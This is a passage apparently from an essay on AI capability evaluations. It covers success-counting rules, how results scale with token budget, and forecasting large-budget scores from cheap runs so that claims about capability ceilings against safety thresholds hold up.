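McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds at least twice. This rule is useful for measuring progress, but a model with a 10% chance of success on each run would meet it only 8% of the time in five runs. An attacker making ten independent attempts with the same model would succeed at least once 65% of the time. For a ceiling claim, evaluators should count any genuine success and run unsolved tasks more times.

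AISI hasn't yet said how flat the curve must be or how large the test's final budget increase must be. Even a good definition would cover only the budget, not elicitation.

### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

AISI is also developing ways to predict results at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones, though it lists whether this is possible among its open questions. Evaluators can check a method on models they have already tested by using only the results up to, say, 10 million tokens to forecast the rest, then comparing the forecasts with the real scores.

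AISI's figures allow a rough version of this check across models. One recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million, a sixfold increase. Applying the same factor to the frontier's two-hour horizon gives 12 hours, compared with AISI's estimate of 14. The forecast is close but too low, and for a ceiling claim an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so forecasts fitted to older ones will often be too low.

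Runs with small budgets also provide little evidence about successes that take a long time, such as finishing "The Last Ones". The number of steps completed gives a forecaster some evidence, but an early lead can be misleading, as GLM-5.2's was.

An evaluator should therefore forecast a range of scores and compare its upper end with the threshold. If the upper end is far below the threshold, the cheap runs may be enough, provided the method has worked on several generations of models and the evaluator has allowed for better elicitation. If the range includes the threshold, the evaluator has to pay for the long runs or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.
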